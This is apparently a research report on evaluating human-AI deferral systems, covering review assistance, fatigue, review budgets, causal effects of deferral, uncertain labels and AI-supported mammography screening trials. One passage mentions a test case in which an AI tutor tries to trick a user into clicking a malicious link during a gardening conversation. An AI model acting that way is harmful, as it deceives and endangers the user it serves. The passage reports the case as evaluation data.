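A later round showed how much practice could matter. Without assistance, individual raters from the same pool had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences, and the combined system now reached 90.3%. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and showing them the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help.

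Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on 122 low-confidence test questions. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. About two thirds of the improvement came from the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On the 76 it had answered incorrectly, the gain of 5.3 points wasn't statistically significant, and people adopted one of the model's suggestions 61% of the time.

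Their second method broke each question into smaller tasks and asked people for help only with the parts the model was unsure about. This worked well for questions that required looking up several separate facts. It failed on all 17 deception transcripts among the low-confidence questions. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided the problem into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

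Assistance can raise people's accuracy while reducing what they add to the system. In Shi and colleagues' study, people's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% with a similar method based on Gemini, but it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that Gemini got wrong on its own. The ceiling for the combined system therefore dropped from 76.6% to about 71%. When people saw three possible answers from Sonnet, the ceiling similarly fell from 78.0% to about 72%. These comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters may account for some of the change.

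An organisation that tests assistance only by its effect on reviewers' accuracy could choose the wrong version of that assistance. A more useful test for a combined human-AI system is how often reviewers correct the model on the cases they will receive.

### How deferral changes the reviewer

A coverage curve based on recorded human decisions assumes that people would have made the same decisions inside the combined system. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. A model had to decide whether each image contained an animal, which is difficult when the animal is distant or camouflaged.

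From earlier records, the researchers calculated that individual people were right on 96.1% of images and the model on 97.2%. Choosing perfectly between the person and the model on each image would give 99.4%. They then showed participants 80 images that the model had deferred, chosen so that its prediction was right on half of them. Each person saw some images with no message, some with a note that the model had deferred, some with its prediction and some with both.

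Telling people that the model had deferred, without showing them its prediction, significantly raised their accuracy. They may have looked more carefully at images they knew were difficult, and seeing the prediction could have anchored their judgment. Bondi and colleagues' planned system deferred 1% of images, so a 10-point change in human accuracy on those images would move joint accuracy by only 0.1 points. At a review budget of 20%, the same change would move it by two points.

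The mix of cases in the queue also affects how people judge them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that common deferral methods send reviewers a disproportionate share of whichever class is rare in the training data. In some of their tests, that class made up about 90% of the deferred cases.

They then asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People were right on 72% of the smooth galaxies when the two kinds were equally common, but on only 62% when 90% of the images were smooth. Similarly, they were less accurate on galaxies that were not smooth when those made up most of the images. People seemed to become suspicious after giving the same answer many times in a row and to switch when they shouldn't have, although this explanation comes from an exploratory analysis.

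Recorded decisions from an evenly mixed set would not show this effect. Based on the balanced group's accuracies, people should have got about 73% right in a queue that was 90% smooth, but they got 65%. At a review budget of 10%, the coverage curve would overstate joint accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. The direction may differ for other tasks. Pesenti and colleagues note that airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss the rare cases instead.

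### Fatigue

Workload can change accuracy within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1997 study of mammogram readers whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. But fatigue isn't inevitable, since accuracy in the galaxy experiment stayed level across all 150 images.

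Suppose a moderator's accuracy falls steadily from 78% to 66% during a shift, and the model would be right on 70% of the cases in the queue. The reviews help for the first two thirds of the queue, then do harm because the moderator has become less accurate than the model. Over the whole shift, the moderator averages 72%, two points better than the model. If the moderator stopped after two thirds of the queue and left the rest to the model, the moderator's average on the reviewed cases would be 74%, and the total gain over the model alone would be a third larger.

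Recent methods try to adjust deferral as people tire, but their evidence comes from simulated reviewers. Mou and colleagues feed the system a record of whether the expert's recent decisions were right, so that it can defer less when the expert is doing badly. The method beat standard deferral on images, chest X-rays and hate speech. In one of the three tests, the simulated experts followed accuracy curves from real annotators. In practice, someone would have to check the expert's decisions soon after they were made. The researchers also tested the method with late, missing or incorrect feedback.

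The simulation by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, makes deferral look easier than it probably is. A simulated reviewer's chance of error depends on how many cases the reviewer has already seen, but not on how ambiguous the image is or anything else about it, so the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the model's. Real reviewers who struggle with the same images as the model would correct fewer of its errors at the same level of fatigue. The researchers' method still did best when they replaced their invented fatigue curve with the one from the 1997 study, but the individual decisions were still simulated.

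### Counting cases, votes or hours

A review budget normally counts the cases sent to people. Counting cases is enough to measure the human work if one person decides each case, but in all three studies of people and language models, the human answer came from a vote. The fact-checking system sent 14.6% of sentences to people. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, this took about 1,540 judgments, enough to give 80% of all 1,918 sentences one rating each.

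Jain and colleagues report that raters completed 25.2 ratings an hour without assistance and 14.8 with the evidence. The table uses these rates to compare four ways of reviewing the same 280 sentences. The last column gives the hours per additional correct decision, compared with leaving all 280 to the model.

| Review of each sentence | Judgments | Hours | Human accuracy | Gain in joint accuracy | Hours per additional correct decision |
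|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rating, no assistance | 280 | 11 | 67.3% | 1.0 points | 0.6 |
| Vote of about 5.5, no assistance | 1,540 | 61 | 71.3% | 1.6 points | 2.0 |
| One rating, with evidence | 280 | 19 | 75.1% | 2.1 points | 0.5 |
| Vote of about 6.4, with evidence | 1,798 | 121 | 84.5% | 3.5 points | 1.8 |

All four rows have the same review budget when it is counted in cases, but the last takes eleven times as long as the first. Without assistance, the first rating of each sentence adds about 19 correct decisions in 11 hours. The remaining votes add about 11 more in 50 hours, or 4.5 hours per additional correct decision. A single rating with evidence takes less than a third as long as the unassisted vote and improves accuracy more.

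These review times are approximate. The unassisted speed comes from the full set of sentences, and the low-confidence ones may take longer. The ratings also come from different rounds, so practice could explain part of the advantage of evidence. The researchers sometimes limited the votes they used per sentence, so the two votes would actually take somewhat less time.

The best use of the hours depends on how accurate people are beyond the first 280 sentences. Having one person rate each additional sentence would help only if the raters were more accurate than the model on those sentences. The fact-checking model became much more accurate as its confidence rose, so raters would soon lose that advantage. Extra votes on the hardest sentences could then be worth the many hours they take. A curve with hours or judgments on the horizontal axis would show where this happens.

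Counting judgments also shows how much of people's time a perfect reviewer might take. The consensus of several volunteers set the right answers for the wildlife images, so it is 100% accurate by definition, while one person was right 96.1% of the time. A curve that assumes a perfect reviewer on such data therefore represents review by a panel, which takes several people's time for each case.

### When the perfect-reviewer curve is still useful

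The perfect-reviewer curve separates the model's contribution from the reviewers'. In the fact-checking study, joint accuracy was 89.3%, 90.3% or 91.3%, depending on the raters' practice and the help they received, even though the model and the 280 deferred sentences stayed the same. With a perfect reviewer, the result is 93.5% in all three cases, so researchers can compare two models or two review scores without recruiting the same people.

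The curve also shows the highest joint accuracy possible for any given choice of cases. Even perfect reviewers could not have raised it above 93.5% by deciding only those 280 sentences. If a system needs 95%, the organisation will have to improve the model, choose different cases or review more of them, because training the reviewers better won't be enough.

This limit is a poor guide to which queue is best for real reviewers. Xu and colleagues tested assistance on 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the model got wrong. A perfect reviewer of all 122 would have raised joint accuracy by 8.0 points. The majority vote of reviewers without assistance was right on 35.2% of the 122, compared with 37.7% for the model, so sending them all to people would have lowered joint accuracy by 0.3 points.

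## Estimating the curve from data

To draw the curves in the previous sections, an evaluator has to know the right answer, the model's decision and the decision a human would make for every case. A research dataset can supply all three because people label every case in advance. A live platform gives each case to either the model or a moderator, so its logs lack some of this information.

| Needed for each case | Research dataset | Live log |
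|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Every case | Often only reviewed cases, where it is the reviewer's own decision |
| Model's score and verdict | Every case | Every case, if the platform also saves them for deferred cases |
| Human decision | Every case | Deferred cases only |

These gaps limit how much of the curve an analyst can estimate from a log. If moderators reviewed the first 500 comments in a queue of 10,000, the analyst can work out the result of 300 reviews by using the model's decisions for the last 200 of those 500. The analyst can't do the same for 700 reviews, because no moderator has seen the next 200 comments.

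The log also doesn't show how many errors the model makes on the cases it keeps. To find out, moderators have to label a random sample of those cases. If the model is wrong on about 2% of these comments, estimating that rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 labels, or six days' work for a team that checks 500 comments a day.

### The effect of deferral on deferred cases

Palomba and colleagues analyse deferral the way medical researchers analyse a treatment. Each case has two potential outcomes, one if a human decides it and one if the model does, and each decision can be right or wrong. The effect of deferral on that case is 1 if only the human would be right, −1 if only the model would be right, and 0 otherwise. A medical researcher sees only one outcome per patient, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't. Deferral is easier to study because the model can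 still produce a decision on a case that a human decides.

The effect of deferral is the average of these values over the deferred cases. For the moderator who misjudges only D among the ten comments, reviewing A and B has effects of 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. Reviewing D and E has effects of −1 and 0, an average of −0.5.

As shown earlier, multiplying this average by the share of cases deferred gives the gain in accuracy over the model alone. Deferral does not change the outcome of the cases the model keeps, so an analyst can calculate the gain without labels for them. Calculating joint accuracy does require those labels.

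The same overall gain can therefore come from very different effects on the deferred cases. In a test on hate speech, one of Palomba and colleagues' systems had a joint accuracy of 90.8% both when humans decided every case and when they decided about a tenth. The model alone reached 87.8%, so the gain was three points both times. But the effect on the deferred cases was 3.1 points with full review and 29.5 points with about a tenth reviewed.

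A large effect may come from a bad model, so it doesn't prove that the system is good. On chest X-rays, a method called asymmetric softmax had an effect of 88.7 points at a target coverage of 0.8, the largest of the seven methods. Its joint accuracy was the lowest, at 63.2%, because its model was right only 51.2% of the time. Another method had an effect of 27.1 points and a joint accuracy of 89.9%.

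The framework assumes that deferring one case doesn't change the outcome of another. Moderators who tire as the queue grows violate that assumption.

### Comparing cases near the cutoff

Sometimes the log doesn't include the model's verdicts on deferred cases. Running the model may be expensive, or a company may refuse to show an outside auditor verdicts it never used. For this situation, Palomba and colleagues suggest regression discontinuity, a method that dates from a 1960 study of scholarships.

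Cases just above and just below the review cutoff are nearly the same, except that humans decide those above it and the model decides those below. If the cutoff is a review score of 0.21, and final decisions are right 85% of the time just above it and 70% just below, the estimated effect of deferral at the cutoff is 15 percentage points. To estimate this effect, the analyst fits a line to accuracy against review score on each side, giving the most weight to cases nearest the cutoff, and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff. The analyst still needs the right answers for cases on both sides.

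The estimate is valid only if neither the model's accuracy nor the human's would jump at the cutoff by itself. The model's accuracy is unlikely to. Palomba and colleagues think the human's might, for instance if experts try harder on cases they know the system has deferred. The data can't confirm this continuity assumption, because each side of the cutoff shows only one decision-maker, but three checks can cast doubt on it:

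- Cases pile up on one side of the cutoff, perhaps because users have learned how to avoid review.
- Accuracy also jumps at a made-up cutoff where the decision-maker doesn't change.
- A jump appears in something that deferral can't affect, such as a random coin flip assigned to each case.

The result applies only to cases near the cutoff, so it estimates the value of a slightly larger budget. More reviews would raise joint accuracy if the estimate is positive, and fewer would if it is negative. The estimate should be near zero at the best budget. In Palomba and colleagues' synthetic data, joint accuracy peaked at a coverage of 0.4. The estimated effect was −36 points at a coverage of 0.2, not significantly different from zero at 0.4 and 0.5, and 49 points at 0.6.

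The method also suits a hospital that hands some of its doctors' cases to a new model. The hospital's log lacks the doctors' decisions on those cases, and the effect of handing a case to the model is the negative of the effect of handing it to a doctor.

### Results on five datasets

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on the synthetic data and on four real datasets: everyday objects, galaxies, hate speech and chest X-rays. They used 70% of each dataset for training, 10% for setting the cutoffs and 20% for testing. For each method and dataset, they tested the average effect at ten coverage levels and, at nine levels, the effect at the cutoff. That makes 665 tests, so they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/665, or about 0.000075.

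With the most accurate method for each dataset, deferral had a significant benefit at most coverage levels on every dataset except the galaxy images. On the galaxy images, joint accuracy rose from 84.3% for the model alone to 85.6% at a coverage of 0.8 and 85.3% at 0.9. Deferral raised accuracy on the deferred images by 6.8 and 9.6 points, respectively, but the p-values of 0.047 and 0.036 are not significant after the correction.

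The evidence is too weak to support Palomba and colleagues' conclusion that deferral would not improve on full automation for the galaxies. The p-value at a coverage of 0.9 implies an uncorrected 95% interval of about 1 to 19 points for the effect. With roughly 200 deferred images, an effect had to be about 18 points to pass the corrected significance threshold, so the test could easily have missed a useful benefit. The results are clearer for a method called differentiable triage, which deferred images on which humans were about 12 points less accurate than its model. At the same coverage, it lowered joint accuracy from 83.6% to 81.7%, a statistically significant drop.

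Regression discontinuity produced few conclusive results on the real data, partly because the test sets were small. On hate speech at a coverage of 0.9, one method showed a significant effect of 35 points at the cutoff. Several estimates for galaxies were significantly negative, but the made-up cutoffs also produced significant jumps. The review scores were bunched around one value, so a tiny change in score could go with a large change in accuracy.

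The chest X-ray results differed by patient sex. With the best method, the benefit of deferral for male patients was significant at every coverage from 0.4 to 0.9 and peaked at 26.2 points at 0.8. For female patients, it was 14.5 points at 0.8 and wasn't significant at any coverage. Palomba and colleagues take this to mean that deferral helps male patients but not female ones.

That conclusion requires a test of the difference between the groups. The reported p-values imply that the difference of 11.7 points at a coverage of 0.8 has a 95% interval of about −2 to 26 points, so it could be due to chance. Comparing significance alone is misleading. For another method at the same coverage, the estimated effect was larger for female patients (18.8 points) than for male patients (17.5 points), but only the male result passed the significance threshold. The possible gap should be tested in a larger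 study, since fewer than 200 X-rays were deferred at this coverage.

### Choosing the cutoff on separate data

An evaluator who tries many cutoffs on a test set and reports the best one will usually overstate the system's accuracy. Suppose a human and a model are equally accurate at every level of the review score, so deferral has no real benefit at any budget. In a test set of 1,000 cases, exactly one of them is right on 200. As the evaluator moves down the queue, each of these 200 cases adds or removes one correct decision with equal probability. The highest point of the running total is about 11 on average, so placing the cutoff there would show a gain of about 1.1 percentage points due entirely to chance.

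Jain and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their fact-checking study. They chose the confidence cutoff of 0.62 because its joint accuracy was among the highest on the same 1,918 sentences they used to report the result. Luck probably explains only part of their gain, because a range of cutoffs below 0.74 also beat the model alone. The gain persisted when they collected new human ratings and kept the cutoff at 0.62. But the sentences and the model's verdicts were the same, so this doesn't show that the cutoff would work on new sentences.

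Xu and colleagues chose cutoffs on 40% of their questions and tested them on the rest. Their main table still reports the best of three deferral rules for each condition, apparently judged by test accuracy, but the three rules differed by only 0.1 points without assistance.

Setting aside separate data for calibration leaves fewer questions for testing. Xu and colleagues planned their study with simulations based on Jain and colleagues' results. The simulations suggested that 1,500 questions would give a 90% chance of detecting a gain over the model alone, but only 952 remained for testing after the calibration questions were set aside. The actual gain, a net four questions, was also much smaller than expected. If the same proportions held, a study would need nearly 9,000 test questions for a 90% chance of detecting it.

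Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. The evaluator splits the cases into five parts, chooses a cutoff on four of them and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set. Every case then counts towards the result, and the cutoff that determines who handles a case is always chosen without using that case.

If the budget is known, the evaluator can use the percentile method described earlier, which sets the cutoff from the review scores alone. Because this method doesn't use the correct answers, it can't favor a cutoff that did well on the validation cases by chance. But it can still send too many or too few cases to review. With 1,000 validation cases and a target of 5%, sampling error alone can put the share of future cases above the cutoff between about 3.6% and 6.4%, or 360 to 640 reviews for 10,000 comments.

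Tied scores can make the system miss its target coverage by much more. On the galaxy images, a method that ranks cases by the model's confidence had the same joint accuracy, 74.3%, at target coverages of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which is also the accuracy of humans deciding every image. Probably so many images shared the most uncertain score that the system deferred all of them at each of these targets. A curve plotted against target coverage would then be wrong, so the evaluator should plot accuracy against the coverage the system achieved.

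### Fixed cutoffs and fixed quotas

Evaluators compute a coverage curve by sorting the whole test set and assigning a fixed share of it to review, which amounts to a quota. A live system may use a fixed cutoff instead. The two methods give the same result only while the incoming cases resemble those used to set the cutoff.

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 comments a day and its moderators can check 500. On an ordinary day, 200 comments have a review score above 0.24, and the model is wrong about 40% of them. Another 300 score between 0.21 and 0.24, and the model is wrong about 25% of those. Its error rate on the remaining 9,500 is 2%. A cutoff of 0.21 uses the budget exactly. On the day of a major news event, the number of comments in each of the top two groups triples. On a quiet day, each of those two groups has 100 comments. The table assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, and that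 the error rate in each group is the same every day and even throughout the group.

| Day | Reviews with a fixed cutoff | Errors left | Reviews with a quota | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 500 | 190 | 500 | 190 |
| News event | 1,500 | 170 | 500 | 435 |
| Quiet | 200 | 196 | 500 | 190 |

On the day of the news event, the fixed cutoff keeps errors low only if moderators can do three times their usual work. The quota stays within budget by raising the cutoff above 0.24, which leaves many more errors. If the platform keeps the old cutoff and moderators check 500 of the 1,500 comments in order of arrival, they can expect to correct 155 errors and leave 480. This leaves more errors than the quota does, because 60% of the comments they check come from the less doubtful group.

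An evaluation on the ordinary day's comments predicts a joint accuracy of 98.1%. On the day of the news event, joint accuracy under the quota is 95.7%, even though the model's accuracy within each group is unchanged. An evaluator can test for this by varying the mix of cases in the test set and recording both joint accuracy and the number of reviews under each rule.

With a strict quota, the platform also has to wait for the whole batch before deciding which comments to review. A platform that can't wait may reset its cutoff every hour based on recent scores. This keeps the workload near the budget, but the workload can still exceed it when traffic changes suddenly.

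Palomba and colleagues point out that when the cutoff changes between batches, analysts can estimate the effect of deferral on cases that score between the lowest and highest cutoffs, even if the model's verdicts on deferred cases are missing. The analysts have to assume that the model's accuracy varies with the review score in a similar way in each batch. This assumption is risky if the cutoff moved because the comments themselves changed.

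### How many cases are behind each point

At small budgets, a point on the curve can depend on very few reviewed cases. These are the numbers at a budget of 0.5%:

| Test set | Cases | Cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Palomba and colleagues, chest X-rays | about 880 | 4 |
| Xu and colleagues | 952 | 5 |
| Jain and colleagues | 1,918 | 10 |
| Palomba and colleagues, hate speech | about 5,000 | 25 |
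| Kivlichan and colleagues, news comments | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |

The bootstrap is a common way to estimate the curve's uncertainty. The evaluator draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator repeats this a few thousand times, recalculates the curve each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results at each budget as the interval.

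The best way to compare two review scores is to calculate both curves on each resample and record the difference. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on 2,000 cases and perfect reviewers check ten of them. One score puts six errors in the queue and the other puts three, so the joint accuracies are 95.3% and 95.15%. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about one percentage point, mainly because the model's accuracy varies from sample to sample. Treating the two results as independent would give the 0.15-point difference a margin of about 1.35 points.

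In a paired comparison, the model's accuracy cancels out, so the difference in joint accuracy is the budget multiplied by the difference in review efficiency. The efficiencies of 0.6 and 0.3 differ by 0.3, with a margin of about 0.42 if the two queues have no cases in common. Multiplying by the budget of 0.005 gives an interval for the difference in joint accuracy of about −0.06 to 0.36 percentage points. Pairing makes the interval far narrower, but ten reviews are still too few to tell which score is better. With 200,000 cases and 1,000 reviews at the same efficiencies, the interval would be 0.13 to 0.17 percentage points.

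The resampling has to match how the data were collected. The ovarian ultrasound study described earlier had several images per patient, and images of the same tumour aren't independent evidence, so an evaluator should resample patients rather than images. When reviewers make mistakes, the result also depends on which reviewers took part. Jain and colleagues' statistical tests of assistance account for differences between raters, but a bootstrap that resamples only sentences would treat the raters' answers as fixed.

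An interval calculated separately at each budget doesn't cover the whole curve at once, so with 20 budgets the true value may well fall outside one or more of the intervals by chance. Resampling the test set also doesn't measure how much the results would change if someone trained the model again. Palomba and colleagues leave this variation out deliberately, since an organisation evaluating a finished system has only one model. But a researcher who claims that one training method is better than another needs several training runs of each.

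### When the right answers are uncertain

These calculations assume the labels are correct, but for many tasks the label is only the majority opinion of a few people. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, calculate how this affects measured accuracy. If experts judge independently and 60% of them would choose the majority label, another expert will match that label 60% of the time on average. The chance of this expert scoring 80 or more on 100 such cases is about 0.00002. Someone guessing at random would score 50 on average, so these cases barely distinguish experts from guessers.

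Rare positives make the problem worse for precision and F1. If 1% of cases are positive and experts agree with the majority 90% of the time, an expert's expected precision is only 8%.

Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. Five radiologists labelled the X-rays, and three others served as the human comparison. Averaged over the findings, these three were about 95% accurate where all five labellers agreed and 63% accurate where only three did. For medical devices on the X-ray, the three radiologists had an F1 of 0.98 where all the labellers agreed, compared with 0.76 for Google's Gemini 3. Where only three labellers agreed, the radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72, slightly below the model's 0.75.

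Some of these comparisons use few cases. For an enlarged heart, the radiologists' lead in F1 was 0.02 overall and 0.35 on the X-rays where the labellers all agreed, but only six of those X-rays showed the condition.

Uncertain labels matter more with deferral because the cases that confuse a model are often the ones on which experts disagree. The queue may therefore have the least reliable labels in the dataset. Suppose a share e of yes-or-no labels is wrong, and these errors are unrelated to those of the reviewers and the model. The measured effect of deferral is then the true effect multiplied by 1 − 2e. If reviewers are right on 85% of the queue and the model on 65%, but 10% of the labels are wrong, their measured accuracies are 78% and 62%, so the effect appears to be 16 points instead of 20.

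The error goes in the other direction when the labels come from the reviewers being evaluated. Suppose three raters guess at random on a yes-or-no question and their majority becomes the label. Each rater will match the label 75% of the time, because their own vote helped decide it, while a fourth person who also guessed would match it only half the time.

Palomba and colleagues' galaxy data has a milder form of this problem. The label is the majority vote of 30 annotators, and the "human" decision is the answer of one of those 30, picked at random. On images where the annotators were guessing, the human would appear to be right about 57% of the time, so the measured effect of deferral is probably somewhat too favourable.

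The bias is much larger in a German mammography dataset that Elangovan and colleagues also analysed. Two doctors read each exam, and a third opinion settled disagreements. The dataset had no separate reader for comparison, so Elangovan and colleagues simulated one by picking one of the recorded opinions at random. This simulated reader was 100% accurate on the 185,245 exams where the two doctors agreed, because their shared opinion was also treated as the correct answer. A coverage curve built from these decisions would make deferral look better than it is.

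An evaluator can avoid this bias by using different people to label and review, as Jain and colleagues did. If each case has enough raters, the evaluator can instead compare each person with the majority of the others.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend that whenever overall performance is below 80%, results be reported separately by level of agreement, with the number of cases and the share of positives at each level. For a combined system, the 80% threshold should be applied to performance on the queue, because joint accuracy can be well above 80% while both the reviewers and the model are far below it on the deferred cases. On a live platform, where the moderator's decision is usually the only label, checking this requires other moderators to relabel a sample of the queue without seeing the original decisions.

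## From simulated curves to systems in use

Even with reliable labels, a coverage curve based on recorded decisions simulates a system that nobody has used. Breast cancer screening is a good field for checking these simulations because researchers have published both simulations on old mammograms and large trials with new ones.

Most European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) describes the Dutch programme, where the two decide independently whether to call a woman back for more tests, and one of them looks again if they disagree. In 2024 the programme screened 874,391 women, called back 2.3% of them and found cancer in 0.72%. The share called back is known as the recall rate. Doctors use "sensitivity" for what this report has so far called recall. About one in four cancers is not found at screening but is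 diagnosed within the next two years, between screening rounds, and is called an interval cancer.

### A simulation with 41,469 examinations

Sarah Verboom and colleagues simulated a different division of work in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (Radiology, 2025). They used 41,469 examinations from Utrecht, performed between 2003 and 2018, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, a summary from the journal's publisher, RSNA. For each examination, the model gave a probability of cancer and a measure of its uncertainty. If the uncertainty was above the review cutoff, the examination went to two radiologists. Otherwise, the model's probability alone determined whether the woman was recalled.

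The researchers chose the review cutoff and the decision threshold on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Radiologists still read 61.9% of examinations, so coverage was about 0.38. The system recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9 for double reading, and detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.7. In a test set of about 20,700 examinations, that is roughly six fewer recalls and two fewer cancers detected.

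The model achieved this despite being less accurate than radiologists. AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload, Maintain Performance* reports that, at the same false positive rate, the model found 61.6% of cancers and double reading found 72.3%. But the model was fairly good at identifying which examinations it could classify accurately. Its AUROC was 0.96 on those it decided and 0.87 on those it deferred.

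In *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, the best of eight uncertainty measures was the entropy of the model's average probability for the most suspicious region of the image. Like p(1 − p), this entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5. The paper compares this measure with sending radiologists the examinations with the highest cancer scores, which is equivalent to ranking comments by toxicity. Radiologists then had to read 91.1% of examinations to match double reading. Without radiologists, the model could maintain cancer detection only by recalling 52.8 women per 1,000.

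In the simulation, 19% of recalls came from the model alone. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could check these recalls. The extra work would be small, about 4.5 recalls per 1,000 examinations, but the old data don't show what radiologists would decide about them.

### What the old readings leave out

For the deferred examinations, the simulation reuses decisions that radiologists made when they were reading every examination. Radiologists may decide differently when their queue changes, although the mix of cases hardly changed here. The deferred examinations included 8.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 9.8 per 1,000 in the others.

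Missing outcomes are a bigger problem. If the model would have recalled a woman whom the radiologists sent home, nobody did the tests that would have shown whether she had cancer. A later diagnosis fills this gap for some women, but it doesn't prove that tests at the time would have found the tumour.

*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian simulation from 2022 with 122,969 examinations, addresses this problem by giving a range of detection rates. An AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. If it cleared examinations with scores of 1–5 without a radiologist and two radiologists read the rest, the detection rate would be 0.60%, or up to 0.63% if screening had also caught the interval cancers that reached the consensus stage. The rate was 0.61% when two radiologists read every examination, so it is unclear whether detection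 would rise or fall. If the system cleared scores of 1–9, the range would be 0.53% to 0.56%, which is lower than double reading even in the best case.

A system may not reach the upper end of such a range when radiologists make the final decision. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, human arbitrators settled disagreements between the AI and a radiologist. They overruled the AI's recall of some women who were later found to have cancer, although the AI had marked the correct location in about half of these cases. A simulation that counts every correct AI recall as a detected cancer would not account for these overruled recalls.

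### PRAIM: AI in German screening

Leibig and colleagues (2022) simulated a similar deferral, in which the AI decided the examinations it was confident about, both normal and suspicious, and radiologists decided the rest. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that this did better on past data than either the AI or the radiologists alone. Their own study, PRAIM, followed a later version of the software in regular use at 12 German screening sites, with 119 radiologists and 461,818 women.

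In regular use, the AI no longer made decisions, but tagged some examinations as normal before the radiologists read them. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed a warning and prompted the radiologist to look again. Two radiologists still read every examination, and at least one of them used the AI in 260,739 cases.

The detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was 37.4 with AI and 38.3 without. These figures depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The adjustment was needed because the radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and some used it for examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the others. Eisemann and colleagues had not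 expected this behaviour, which a simulation on old readings could not have revealed, and had to change their analysis plan.

Radiologists also rejected more than half of the 2,233 warnings they saw. The 1,077 they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. Some of the rejected warnings may have been for real cancers, but finding out takes two to three years of follow-up, as does measuring the effect on interval cancers.

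### MASAI: a randomised trial in Sweden

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) already report such results for MASAI, a trial in the Swedish screening programme, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations with an AI score of 1–9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

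This arrangement cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion* summarises, the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

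HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a set margin. It didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because counts this small are compatible with anything from about a third fewer to nearly a fifth more.

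Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Sensitivity is detected cancers divided by the sum of detected and interval cancers, so it can rise a lot even if screening prevents few interval cancers. The AI group had about 74 more detected cancers than the control group's rate would predict, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The other additional cancers might have surfaced at a later screening, or might never have caused harm. The expert panel leans towards a real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Eisemann and colleagues are more cautious about the additional cancers in PRAIM, where the largest relative increase was in very early tumours that may never become invasive.

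Screening results are harder to compare with the measures in earlier sections because more thorough screening increases the number of cancers counted. In a labelled dataset, a toxic comment counts as toxic whether or not anyone reviews it.

### How far the trials test the simulations

| | Hybrid reading (simulated) | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Model alone on 38% of examinations, two radiologists on the rest | One or two radiologists, depending on the AI score | Two radiologists on every examination |
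| Radiologists' workload | 38% fewer examinations | 44% less reading | Every examination still read twice |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.6 vs 6.7 | 6.4 vs 5.0 | 6.7 vs 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 23.6 vs 23.9 | 22 vs 20 (interim) | 37.4 vs 38.3 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | Can't be observed | 1.55 vs 1.76 | Awaiting follow-up |

The second number in each pair is for double reading without AI.

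The trials had better detection results than the simulation, but this doesn't mean the simulation was too pessimistic. In both MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists read every examination, so coverage was zero. The AI flagged suspicious examinations or areas for them, whereas radiologists in Verboom and colleagues' simulation got no such help. Verboom and colleagues also chose the cutoffs to match double reading with as little work as possible, not to find more cancers.

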